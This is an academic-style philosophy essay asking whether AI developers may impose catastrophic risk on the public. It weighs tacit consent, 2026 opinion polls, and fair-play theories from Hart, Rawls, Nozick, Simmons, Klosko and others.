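AI developers announce new models, and some publish the results of safety tests, but unlike the chairman, they have never asked whether anyone objects. Opponents of the companies, such as those behind the "Do not accept" campaign, have come closest to asking the public, but they have no power to act on the answer. Many of the eight billion people at risk have probably never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, and small children could not understand the question. Simmons's first condition therefore fails for nearly everyone.

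There has also been no set period for objecting. A company usually trains a model before the public hears of it, so it has already imposed part of the risk by the time anyone could object. A defender of tacit consent also cannot say when the period for objecting ended. Nobody told the public of a deadline, such as one year after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If the period is still open, people who are silent today may still object, so their silence does not yet count as consent. Because consent covers only particular acts, each more dangerous model would also need its own period for objections.

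Whether objecting is easy depends on what counts as an objection. In a free country, anyone can write to a newspaper or hold up a sign. But the board members' silence matters because the chairman needs their agreement, and by objecting they would have withheld it. A citizen who writes to an AI company to refuse the risk has expressed her opinion, but the company will carry on as before. In some other countries, she could also be imprisoned for criticising a technology that the government supports, which would violate the condition on severe consequences.

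If continued residence is taken as a sign of consent, the way to refuse is to leave. In Plato's *Crito*, which Simmons discusses, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any grown man who dislikes them may take his property and go. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thinks a state could make residence a genuine sign of consent by offering its citizens a similar choice. He says that anyone who calls the choice involuntary because leaving would be unpleasant is confusing convenience with necessity.

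Simmons agrees that a state could meet some of his conditions by presenting people with a clear choice and a deadline, and even by paying the poor to emigrate. But most people value their home, family and friends most, and they cannot take these with them. For many people, leaving would be a disaster, even if a small one, so he doubts that staying could count as consent even then.

Frontier AI does not require deciding between Tussman and Simmons, because people cannot escape its risks by moving away. Locke assumed that people who rejected a government could go and live somewhere beyond its reach, but a global catastrophe would reach everywhere on Earth. A woman who emigrates from California to Chile escapes American law, while her chance of dying in an extinction stays the same.

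### The freedom to object

A defender of AI development could say that the board meeting is the wrong model. Nobody formally asked the public to approve cars, electricity or the internet. People argued about them, campaigned for rules and chose whether to buy them. AI has had years of open debate, and some of the loudest warnings have come from the industry itself. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that data centres have become a prominent issue in major political races. More than a billion people have chosen to use chatbots. If people in a free society know about a danger, can object with little effort or risk and mostly don't, it may seem reasonable to conclude that they accept it.

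This defence is partly right. Citizens of free countries can object to AI without losing their jobs or their liberty, so Simmons's condition that dissent must not have severe consequences holds for them. And no society could function if every change needed a formal vote of everyone it affected.

But silence does not count as an answer just because people are generally free to speak. When someone in England applies to build a block of flats, the council publishes the plans, usually gives the neighbours three weeks to comment and tells them where to write. This procedure is much closer to the chairman's question than the AI debate is. Yet neighbours who say nothing have at most passed up a chance to influence the council's decision, and have not consented to the risk of the building falling on them.

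If silence counts as consent because people are free to object, as this defence holds, then an objection must count as a refusal. In October 2026, a small group held up signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, asking for restrictions on AI. By the defender's reasoning, they have refused, so a developer would have no licence to endanger them. But it cannot impose a risk of extinction on everybody else without also imposing it on them.

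Wide use of AI does not show that people accept the risk either. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but most adults say the technology is moving too fast and expect it to make their personal data less secure. More Americans expect AI to affect society negatively than positively.

### What silent people think

Opinion polls can test whether silent people agree, because pollsters ask people who would never have written a letter or joined a protest. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% thought it was too slow, and about a quarter thought it was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage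 points, so the true share who think it is too fast is probably between 61% and 67%. Among those polled, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast.

Offering people a "not sure" option makes little difference to the main result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16% chose that answer. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but only 19% said "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The two polls did not ask exactly the same question, so the comparison is rough.

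Wording can matter more when the question is about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents. He leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to answer because they can be badly misleading. The table gives four of the five surveys and the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
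|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Harm or good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Annenberg, June and July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | 42% negative | 17% positive |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad | 2% extremely good |
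| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | Pace of development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

In the fifth survey, by Gallup in May, only 9% of 3,270 adults gave the positive answer. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's, and this lowers the positive share. But negative views were more common than positive ones in all five surveys. Americans have not become more comfortable with AI after years of debate. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, in slightly different words, about twice as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one.

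Most of these questions are not about catastrophe. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs or their electricity bills. The question closest to frontier AI risk, from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser also describes, was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Even these answers do not show how many would refuse the risk. A person can be very concerned about an operation and still decide to have it, and because the question says "could potentially", respondents may have been expressing concern about even a remote possibility.

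But many Americans want more control over the technology. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

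Opinion of AI is much more favourable in many other countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes that worry is high in Western countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of people in the United States call AI's present effect on society negative and 10% call it positive, while most call it mixed. A developer could fairly say that critics who speak of "the public" often mean the American public.

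Silence is a reliable sign of agreement only if people who disagree usually speak up, and American polls are enough to show that they don't. If New Yorkers think like other Americans, about four million adults in the city believe that AI is developing too fast, yet only a small group stood outside City Hall. Anyone who took silence for approval would have been wrong about most of those who stayed silent.

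The same polls cannot show that any particular person has refused the risk. AP-NORC spoke to 2,140 people, and their answers are good evidence of how opinions divide among American adults, but not of what any particular adult outside the sample thinks. Even the people who answered were only giving an opinion. Nobody had asked them for permission or told them that a developer would act on their reply, so by Raz's definition they neither gave consent nor withheld it. Someone who says "too fast" might accept the risk from a slower programme, and someone who says "about right" may never have considered the chance of extinction.

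An opinion also does not undo consent already given. The board member who hates early mornings would tell a pollster that Tuesday at eight is a terrible time, but she would still have to attend. Similarly, if people had validly consented to frontier AI risk, later complaints to pollsters would not by themselves withdraw that consent. The objection to treating their silence as consent is that nobody asked them, and favourable polls would not weaken that objection.

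Positive feelings in 34 countries therefore do not make it permissible to impose the risk there either. They may be evidence that many people would agree if a developer asked, but none of them has waived a claim by feeling hopeful.

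## The principle of fair play and the acceptance of benefits

People can owe something to others without having consented to it. *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (Tosi, 2018) introduces the principle with the case of a town that runs its trains without ticket barriers and trusts passengers to pay at a machine. One man walks past the machine every morning and rides for free. He has never promised to pay, and he plainly does not agree to. Still, he seems to be taking advantage of the passengers whose fares keep the trains running. Under the principle of fair play, he owes his fare because he benefits from what they pay.

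Philosophers have mostly used the principle to explain why people should obey the law. Hardly anyone has consented to be governed, even tacitly, but nearly everyone benefits from courts, armies and clean air, which exist because other people pay taxes and follow the rules. An AI developer might similarly argue that people who benefit from AI have a duty to accept its risks, but this argument depends on when benefits create duties.

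### Hart's principle and Rawls's conditions

H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, stated the principle of fair play in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, he argued, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to the same restraint from everyone who has benefited. Suppose the households in a dry valley stop watering their lawns so that the crops survive a drought. One man sells his crop like everyone else but keeps watering his lawn. On Hart's account, he has a duty to stop even though he never promised to. He owes that duty to the neighbours who stopped watering, though officials may enforce the rule.

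The American philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller list of conditions in 1964. The scheme must be just and must benefit everyone in it. It must work only if everyone or nearly everyone takes part, and taking part must require a sacrifice from each person or restrict her freedom. Someone who knows that the others will do their part must be able to share the benefits without doing hers. Lastly, she must have accepted the benefits.

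Hart had asked only whether a person benefited. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, shows the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting one by imagining that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with an experimental drug. The drug makes him much stronger and cleverer, so he has benefited, but nobody would say that he accepted the benefit.

Simmons thinks that two of Rawls's other conditions are too strict. Suppose a town bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the residents ignored the ban. The rule is wasteful, but a resident who secretly waters his lawn still takes advantage of those who obey. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme must be just, since even criminals who plan a robbery together seem to owe it to one another to do their part. He proposes that people who accept a scheme's benefits are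 obliged to bear burdens in proportion to the benefits it allots them. Someone the scheme treats badly would owe little, and its injustice might still give everyone a stronger reason to oppose it.

### Nozick's loudspeakers and books

Nozick's best-known counterexample involves a neighbourhood with a public address system. Some of your 364 adult neighbours find the equipment and decide to broadcast entertainment. They post a list that gives each adult, including you, one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. The others take their turns for 138 days, and then yours comes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and laughed at a story or two. Nozick thinks you still have no duty to give up your day. You may have known that 364 days of other people's entertainment were not worth giving up a day of your own, and you would rather have had no broadcasts.

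Nozick uses the case to show that a person can benefit from a cooperative scheme, and even enjoy it, without owing it any work. He thinks it would still not be enough to require that the benefits be worth more to her than what she gives up by doing her share. She might gain barely more than she gave up while her neighbours value the broadcasts highly, and it is hard to see why she should owe as much as they do. Simmons answers that a fair share need not be an equal share, so someone who gets little from the broadcasts might owe an hour of work while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half.

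In another of Nozick's cases, someone throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. The householders did nothing to get the books, though some of them may find the books worth the price. Nozick argues that neither a person nor a group may give people benefits and then charge for them. Otherwise, anybody could put you in debt by doing you a favour you never asked for. He concludes that fair play cannot replace consent, and that your neighbours may not make you contribute unless you have agreed to.

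### Fetching water from the well

Simmons thinks these cases defeat only the version of the principle on which merely receiving a benefit is enough to create a duty to contribute. Suppose the water in a neighbourhood's pipes turns yellow and starts to taste bad. At a meeting, most residents vote to dig a well and share the cost of maintaining it, but Jones announces that he wants nothing to do with it. Once the well is working, he goes there every night to take water that nobody will miss. Jones has not consented, since he refused in front of everyone, but Simmons thinks he owes his share of the upkeep because he has gone out of his way to get the benefit. If so, Nozick is wrong that only consent can create such a duty.

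On this account, a person accepts a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. People usually accept readily available benefits, which they can easily avoid, by trying to get them. Jones, for example, could have avoided his by staying at home. Other benefits are open, which means people cannot avoid them without considerable inconvenience. A woman who asks the police to watch her house while she is away gets a readily available benefit, but the patrols that make the whole town safer give her an open one. Nozick's broadcasts are also open, because you would have to stay indoors with the windows shut to escape them.

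People can accept open benefits, but only if they know that the benefits come from a cooperative scheme, do not see these benefits as forced on them, and think the benefits are worth the burdens involved. Suppose the neighbours connect Jones's pipes to the well without asking him. He owes a share of the work only if he knows where the water comes from and would rather have both the water and the work than neither.

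This excuses some people who look like free riders. In Simmons's example, Willie rents a flat in a neighbourhood whose residents spend their weekends tending gardens and public land. He likes the result as much as anyone, but he would rather live somewhere ugly than give up his weekends, so he does nothing, and his neighbours call him a free rider. Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets forty hours a week and enjoys the surroundings just as much. It would be absurd to tell Sam to rake leaves, and Simmons sees no relevant difference between the two men. The comparison is persuasive about gardens, but it would be less obvious that neither man owed anything if the residents maintained a flood wall that kept both of them alive.

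### Do citizens accept what the state provides?

Most benefits of government are open, since the only way to escape the protection of the law and the army is to emigrate. Simmons thinks that few citizens accept these benefits in his sense. Many barely notice them. Others think that their taxes cost more than the benefits are worth, or see themselves as buying services from the government rather than sharing in their fellow citizens' efforts. He also doubts that a modern state is a cooperative scheme, because its citizens have no common plan or sense of working together. He concludes that fair play explains the political duties of very few people, if any. Rawls had also given up this use of the principle by 1971, because he could find no voluntary act by which ordinary citizens took on such a duty.

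Song (2012), in *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, agrees with Simmons that fair play requires acceptance but thinks that most citizens meet the requirement. He also doesn't think that fair play needs a shared purpose, since a tennis player who cheats takes unfair advantage of her opponent even though each wants the other to lose. As evidence that citizens accept what the state provides, Song cites American surveys in which 95.7% of respondents called voting at least somewhat important, and 91.4% rated the importance of paying taxes at 5 or more out of 7.

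These figures show wide support for the American system of government. They are weaker evidence of acceptance, because someone can think paying taxes is important and still believe their own taxes are too high for what they get.

### Goods that nobody can do without

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that Nozick's cases are convincing only because they involve goods people can easily live without, such as broadcasts, which he calls discretionary. Other goods, such as physical security, are necessary for any acceptable life, so we can presume that everyone wants them. Some of these are also public goods, meaning that their suppliers cannot practicably keep anyone from benefiting. Klosko holds that receiving essential public goods is enough to create an obligation to contribute, if the goods are worth the burden of providing them and the scheme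 divides benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service for men and women, but one man would rather go about his business. As with the loudspeakers, the scheme has sprung up around him and he has done nothing to accept it. But he is safe because the others serve, and Klosko thinks the man clearly has a duty to serve too, unless a stronger moral claim overrides it.

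The duty depends on the defence having a reasonable chance of success. In 1836, a Mexican army surrounded the defenders of the Alamo, who had almost no hope of winning. Their commander let anyone who wanted to leave go. Klosko thinks the group could not have obliged a dissenter to stay, because the burden was so great and success so unlikely.

Klosko also thinks that once a scheme fairly provides essential goods, it may require people to help pay for discretionary ones, such as roads. A libertarian will worry that a government that supplied an army might then charge for loudspeakers too. Klosko's main safeguard is that the whole package must remain fair and worth its cost, but if the army is valuable enough, the package could be worth its cost even with many unwanted loudspeakers.

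Richard Arneson had already revised the principle for public goods in 1982. He requires acceptance only where people can accept or refuse a good. Nozick's books create no duty on this version, because the thrower could have withheld them. Unlike Klosko, Arneson does not require a public good to be essential. If his other conditions hold, the good need only be worth its cost to each recipient and the burdens fair.

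In a later handout, Arneson (2011) adds that people can free-ride without meaning to. A man who takes someone's car without permission acts wrongly even if he has no bad motive. Arneson thinks that someone who uses a public good without paying her fair share likewise acts wrongly even if she does not know the relevant facts, though she may not deserve blame. This comparison assumes part of what Nozick denies, because the car's owner already has a right to the car, whereas Nozick asks whether people gain any right against their neighbours by broadcasting to them.

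### Refusing what will come anyway

Klosko agrees with Simmons about goods that people can withhold. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), he describes a woman named Beth who refuses to join a scheme that supplies well water. Even if the members carry pitchers to her door or connect her pipes to the well, she owes them nothing. He also says that if Beth refuses a kidney transplant she needs to survive, and doctors sedate her and operate anyway, she owes nothing to the donation scheme that supplied the kidney, because the doctors overrode a choice that was hers to make.

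Suppose instead that the neighbours clean the groundwater beneath the whole neighbourhood, which is everyone's only source of water. They cannot leave Beth out, so she loses nothing by refusing. Klosko is suspicious of refusals like this, and asks how the person would cope if refusing really meant going without. A pacifist who would sincerely rather face an invasion than have soldiers defend him may well have a good answer, but a man who says he does not need an army because he owns a pistol does not have one.

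Renzo (2013), in *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, looks for a middle position. Klosko presumes that everyone wants essential goods and says that the duty to contribute comes from actually receiving them. Renzo objects that some people refuse such goods, even though refusing may be irrational, and that making them contribute to goods they do not want is paternalistic. If the argument is that they would want the goods if they were rational, it seems to rely on hypothetical consent after all.

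Renzo's own example also involves piped water. During the spread of a deadly virus, the government adds an antidote to the water of everyone who pays a special tax. Anna refuses to pay, expecting to go without the antidote and die early, but the government secretly gives it to her anyway. Renzo thinks she owes nothing as a matter of fairness, because she was not trying to live off anyone else's payments. He thinks she would owe the tax if she had known about the secret policy and refused only to avoid paying.

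He then imagines that Anna deceives herself instead of lying to others. She does not want to pay, so she dwells on her strong immune system until she believes that she doesn't need the antidote. She no longer takes it willingly, so by Simmons's test she has not accepted it. Renzo thinks she still owes the tax, because her belief comes from a wish to benefit at others' expense. In his view, she has no duty if she would still refuse the antidote without that wish distorting her thinking, even if her refusal is foolish.

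Nobody else can tell for certain whether Anna is sincere. Renzo proposes that when a public good is essential, others may treat a person as if she had the duty to pay unless she gives plausible reasons for refusing. Railway companies do something similar when they charge passengers who say they have lost their tickets, even though some are telling the truth. An honest woman who cannot explain herself might therefore have to pay money she does not owe. Renzo considers this morally regrettable but thinks encouraging everyone to pretend would be worse. A strict libertarian could not accept this rule, because it takes money from someone who, by Renzo's own account, has no duty to pay.

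### Does benefiting already include wanting?

Song (2023), in *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, argues that an acceptance theory can deal with dishonest refusals without any such rule. A neighbour who enjoys safer streets but avoids reading notices about the night patrol, for fear of having to join it, is to blame for her ignorance, so she owes her share just as if she had read them. Arneson raises the harder case of a racist who rejects a scheme because it gives black and white members the same return for their contributions. In 2012 Song held that such a person owes nothing if he genuinely does not want the benefits. By 2023 Song allowed that the racist might owe a share if he is to blame for his belief.

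In *Cooperation and Public Goods*, the philosopher Garrett Cullity says he thinks free riding can be unfair even when the free rider has not accepted the benefits. In one of his examples, which Song discusses, pollution from fishing boats threatens the catch in a lake. All the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and pay for the lake's upkeep. The last man says he is only going on as he always has, and the others can find another lake if they do not want to benefit him. He seems to act unfairly, although he has not agreed to anything.

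Song replies that the man seems unfair because we suspect him of wanting the cleaner lake. He describes a village with one source of drinking water, which it can filter only with the stomach linings of cows, so the villagers must spend one day a month slaughtering cows. A vegetarian who regards this as murder would rather drink the polluted water, but she cannot get it. She receives cleaner water and does none of the work, yet few people would call her unfair.

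To decide whether the vegetarian benefits overall, we have to weigh her health against her horror at the slaughter, and Song thinks only her own attitudes can settle this. He concludes that a person benefits from a scheme only if she wants what it provides, given the burdens it imposes, so theories based on the receipt of benefits implicitly rely on acceptance.

This does not follow, because a person's values can determine whether she benefits even if she has not accepted anything. Suppose another villager cares most about her health but has misread a laboratory report and thinks the old water was safe. By her own values, the filter is well worth a day's work a month, yet she does not want it. Klosko and Arneson can still say that she owes a share.

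The table shows what the different views imply about the neighbourhood's water.

| | Jones refuses to join but fetches water at night | Neighbours pipe well water to Beth after she refuses it | Neighbours clean everyone's groundwater, and Beth would honestly rather do without | Neighbours clean everyone's groundwater, and Beth convinces herself that she doesn't need it, to avoid the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
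| Simmons and Song | Owes a share | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes a share if she is to blame for her mistake |
| Klosko | Owes a share | Owes nothing | Owes a share unless she has good reasons and can say how she would cope | Owes a share |
| Arneson | Owes a share | Owes nothing | Owes a share if the clean water is worth the work to her | Owes a share if the clean water is worth the work to her |
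| Renzo | Owes a share | Owes nothing | Owes nothing, but others may treat her as if she did unless she gives plausible reasons | Owes a share if she would otherwise want the water |

All five philosophers agree about well water, because the neighbours can withhold it. None of them would let Nozick's book thrower charge a householder who did not want the books. They disagree about groundwater, which Beth cannot refuse and the neighbours cannot withhold. Simmons and Song hold that Beth owes nothing for the groundwater unless she wants it in exchange for her labour or is to blame for failing to see its value, and a libertarian can accept this view. Klosko holds that her neighbours can acquire a claim to her labour through work she neither asked for nor wanted.

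### Rules as contract terms

Tosi disagrees with Simmons even about Jones. He thinks fair play requires people to follow a scheme's rules, and the well scheme has no rule that lets newcomers take water in return for sharing the upkeep. Jones may owe compensation for taking his neighbours' property, as he would if one person had dug the well, but he has not broken the principle of fair play. If the rules required anyone who draws water to help clean the well, fair play would require Jones to do so.

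Tosi compares such rules to the terms of a contract. They specify what a person owes, and she commits herself to them by accepting the benefits, much as she would by signing. He adds that merely receiving the benefits is sometimes enough, but he does not defend this claim or say when it holds. His comparison explains why Jones could not take the water and bake cakes for the neighbours instead of cleaning the well. Likewise, a builder who has agreed to mend a roof cannot paint the fence instead, even if that work is worth as much.

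The philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that fairness can require people to follow every rule of a useful scheme. He imagines a leaking lifeboat in which most of the passengers, but not you, want Bob to decide what to do. Bob orders everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks that fairness requires you to bail but not to do the rest.

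Tosi replies that people who disagree about what works often have to accept one another's pointless rules to get anything done. If each passenger will bail only when the others commit to her favourite rule, the boat sinks unless they can make binding compromises. The need for compromise is a good reason for passengers to keep any bargain they make. But you never wanted Bob in charge and have made no bargain, so it does not show that you owe Sally $50.

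## Whether accepting AI's benefits licenses its risks

A developer who appeals to fair play does not have to show that anyone consented. Suppose an AI system detects a woman's tumour early enough for a surgeon to remove it. She also uses a chatbot at work, and AI has made some of her shopping cheaper. The developer can argue that these benefits come from the same research that creates a chance of catastrophe, so she may not take the benefits and object to the risk, just as Jones may not drink from the well and refuse to help clean it.

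Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has said something similar to part of this argument. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026), he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy to generate AI output unless the output improved health, education, public services and business. He gave the example of a doctor who has more time for patients because AI writes up the visit and enters the billing codes. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports that he also thought AI might turn out to be a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and wealthy economies.

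Nadella was talking about electricity, not catastrophes, and about what the public will tolerate, which may differ from what it has a right to refuse. He also treated benefits as necessary for the industry to keep its permission. That does not make them sufficient, and providing benefits does not entitle the industry to endanger the people who receive them.

To get from benefits to a licence, a developer has to establish five things:

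1. AI development is a cooperative scheme.
2. People accept its benefits, or receive benefits of a kind that creates duties without acceptance.
3. The benefits depend on the risk.
4. Exposure to the risk is a fair share of the scheme's burdens.
5. A person who owes that share has no claim against being put at risk.

### A scheme or a product

Under Hart's principle, people who benefit from others' restraint owe their share to those who restrained themselves. A woman who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT has not taken advantage of anyone's restraint, and she owes OpenAI nothing beyond the fee. Someone with a free account owes OpenAI nothing either, just as people who eat a shop's free samples owe the shop nothing in return.

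Tosi's *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* (2015) holds that a cooperative scheme exists only if rules govern how its benefits and burdens are distributed, and people regard those rules as requirements, not just as patterns they have come to expect. In a simple scheme, most participants must regard the rules this way. In a legal system, it is enough if officials do and everyone else recognises the rules as valid. No rule accepted in either way assigns the public the burden of frontier AI risk.

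A developer might say that the cooperative scheme includes many more people than its customers. Companies trained their models on text that millions of people wrote, they build on science that taxpayers funded, and they rely on the public's willingness to let inventors try things. This does look something like cooperation, but the in this case the contributors are the writers, the taxpayers and the tolerant public. Developers have gained more from those contributions than almost anyone, so if fair play creates a debt here, they owe most of it.

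The principle fits AI better when developers make sacrifices for one another. Suppose five companies agree to train no model above a certain level until they know how to test it safely. Four keep to the agreement and lose a year's sales. The fifth benefits from the safer conditions but secretly trains a model above the agreed level. Like the lawn waterer, it takes unfair advantage of the others' restraint.

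### Taking a benefit when the risk comes anyway

People who sign up for a chatbot accept its benefits on any theory of acceptance, because they seek them out. But Jones, who takes water from a well his neighbours dug in A. John Simmons's example, could have avoided both the water and the work by staying at home, whereas someone who closes her ChatGPT account is still exposed to the risks of AI.

Suppose a company builds a dam that floods a farmer's field against his will, and he catches fish in the floodwater. He takes the fish knowingly and willingly, but he can still object to the flood, since going without fish would not have kept his field dry. To find out whether he accepts the flood, we would have to ask whether he would rather have both the fish and the flood or neither. Similarly, a chatbot user shows that she prefers AI risk with a chatbot to the same risk without one, but this leaves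 open whether she would choose both over neither.

Many other people receive AI's benefits without choosing to accept them. A patient may never learn that software read her scan before the radiologist did. Klosko holds that receiving a benefit creates an obligation only if the benefit is an essential public good. Most AI products are not public goods, because companies can withhold them from anyone who does not pay. A few AI benefits might qualify. If AI helped scientists develop a vaccine that ended a pandemic, even people who had never used AI would be safer. Klosko could then say that these people owe something towards the cost of the vaccine. They would be obliged to accept frontier AI risk only if producing the vaccine involved that risk.

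### Whether the benefits need the risk

The benefits people enjoy today come from models that already exist. If every developer stopped training more capable models tomorrow, hospitals could keep using the ones they have, and Nadella's doctor could keep seeing patients while AI took notes.

A developer can reply that today's services are cheap partly because investors expect to profit from future models, and that if progress stopped, prices might rise and some companies might fail. This is plausible, but it shows only that riskier development helps pay for the service, not that using the service obliges people to accept the risk. If a café sells cheap coffee because its owner hopes to strike oil by drilling under the street, buying the coffee does not oblige customers to put up with the drilling.

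Future benefits are more likely than current ones to require riskier systems. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might need AI much more capable than today's. But nobody has yet received that cure, so nobody can owe anything in return for it. A promise of future benefits may still be a good reason to accept a risk.

Even for future benefits, a developer would have to show that no safer route exists. In *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice*, Shrader-Frechette (2007) argues that when polluters assume they have no alternative without investigating in detail, the assumption becomes self-fulfilling. Farmers can replace many pesticides with biological pest control, for example, and they use others only to make produce look better. When polluters say that an alternative would cost too much, she asks who would bear the cost. For AI, the alternatives include systems built only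 for medical research, longer testing and slower progress. Developers would bear some of the cost in lost profits, which are a weak excuse for endangering other people. But some patients would also die before a delayed cure arrived, and developers are right to count those deaths.

Accepting one danger for the sake of a benefit does not mean accepting every other danger from the same source. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, finds it plausible that the American public accepts some risk from power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides in exchange for cheaper electricity. He does not think this acceptance extends to mercury, which comes from the same plants but builds up in food and can do lasting damage to the nervous systems of an unlucky few.

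Lercher supports this with two imaginary pollutants. One kills one in every million people exposed to it, and the other shortens everyone's life by a millionth, or about half an hour. He treats the total risk as equal but thinks nearly everyone would call the first much worse. Someone who tolerates a chatbot's mistakes because it saves her time has accepted something like the lost half hour. That doesn't mean she has accepted a chance of death, even if the two losses could be calculated to have the same total.

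### A fair share of the danger

On Simmons's version of fair play, people must bear burdens in proportion to the benefits they get. Developers cannot distribute the risk of extinction that way. Suppose AI earns a company's founder $10 billion over ten years and saves a nurse $3,000, while exposing each of them to a 1% chance of death. He gains more than three million times as much as she does, so if 1% were a fair share of the risk for him, hers would be about one in 300 million.

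Conscription is the developer's best example of a deadly burden people may owe to one another. About 2.5% of the Americans who served in the Second World War died. If a country can fairly ask its citizens to bear that risk, a 1% risk may not seem outrageous. But the inhabitants of Klosko's threatened territory needed an army to survive, whereas people could do without most of AI's present benefits for a few more years.

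If Aaronson is right about the other dangers that AI might avert, the comparison with conscription is much closer. But the case for bearing the risk would then rest on averting those dangers, so someone who used a chatbot every day would have no greater obligation to bear it than someone who had never used one.

### From owing a share to losing a claim

Even if a developer could establish all of this, fair play would only give people a duty to do something. The developer would still lack a licence to impose risk, because that requires people to no longer have a claim against it. Suppose Jones owes his neighbours some work on the well. They may demand it, and perhaps they may make him pay if he refuses. But they may not store explosives under his house, even if that would be more useful to them than his labour, because owing them work does not change his rights over his body and his home.

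A duty of fair play can remove a person's claim against being harmed. For example, ten farmers beside a river that floods every spring might protect their village by opening a sluice onto one farm, a different one each year. A farmer who has stayed dry for nine years because the others took their turns owes them his turn in the tenth. Since he has a duty to let them flood his field, he has no claim against their doing so, and they may open the sluice. But they may do so only because the rules of their scheme require each farmer to take a turn being flooded. No comparable rule requires people to accept exposure to catastrophe in return for using AI.

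Whether anyone could create such a rule is closely related to a problem Tosi addresses about governments. Philosophers used to ask whether citizens owe the state obedience. Several now ask instead whether the state has a moral power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by its own decision. Individuals have some such powers. When a woman gives her bicycle to a friend, her decision makes it permissible for him to ride away on it.

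The legal philosopher William Edmundson argues that fair play cannot give officials such a power. Suppose the state announces a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, but drivers settle on 65 and the roads work well. Fair play then requires people to drive at 65. Even if drivers settle on 55, Edmundson thinks their duty comes from that shared practice and not from the announcement. Officials can only propose a rule and hope that people adopt it.

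Tosi replies that complicated schemes, such as states, have rules about who may change the rules. People who owe it to one another to follow the scheme's rules also owe it to one another to accept properly made changes. Part of cooperating is accepting that you do not decide alone how you will contribute, and that what you are required to do may later change. An official can therefore create a duty before anyone has begun to comply, as long as the scheme as a whole is fair.

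The most direct way to turn accepted benefits into a licence is through a power to change what is permissible. According to the philosopher David Copp, whose account Tosi uses, a legitimate state can make wrong acts permissible and permissible acts wrong. Such a state might make it permissible for a company to impose a risk on its citizens, but the company has no such power. OpenAI can change its prices and its terms for customers, but it holds no office in a scheme whose rules let it change what may be done to the public.

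Even a state's power has limits on this account. Tosi holds that every new rule counts towards the overall balance of benefits and burdens, and that a rule could upset this balance so badly that the scheme became unfair and the officials lost their power. A new speed limit is unlikely to do that, but allowing a private company to take a 1% chance of killing everyone might, because the burden on people could outweigh everything else the scheme gives them.

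### Who may complain

A developer might argue, more modestly, that a willing user keeps her claim but is in no position to press it. A novelist who uses a chatbot to edit every chapter looks hypocritical when she demands that its developer stop doing research, and the developer may feel entitled to ignore her.

A person can lose the standing to complain about an act that is still wrong. A burglar whose own house is burgled will get little sympathy, but the second burglar cannot defend himself by citing the first man's crimes. Even if the novelist should keep quiet, her neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, can make the same complaint without hypocrisy. Since both women face the same risk, the developer would gain very little by discrediting the novelist.

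Shrader-Frechette draws almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that anyone who gains unfairly from seriously harmful pollution has a duty to help stop it. Factories in northwest Indiana spend less on controlling their pollution and so can charge less for metal goods, which saves distant customers money while the people nearby breathe the fumes. Wealthier areas send their rubbish to incinerators in poor parts of Chicago. She estimates that the average American household saves about $650 a year by buying clothes from sweatshops, more than four times what it gives in foreign aid through taxes and donations.

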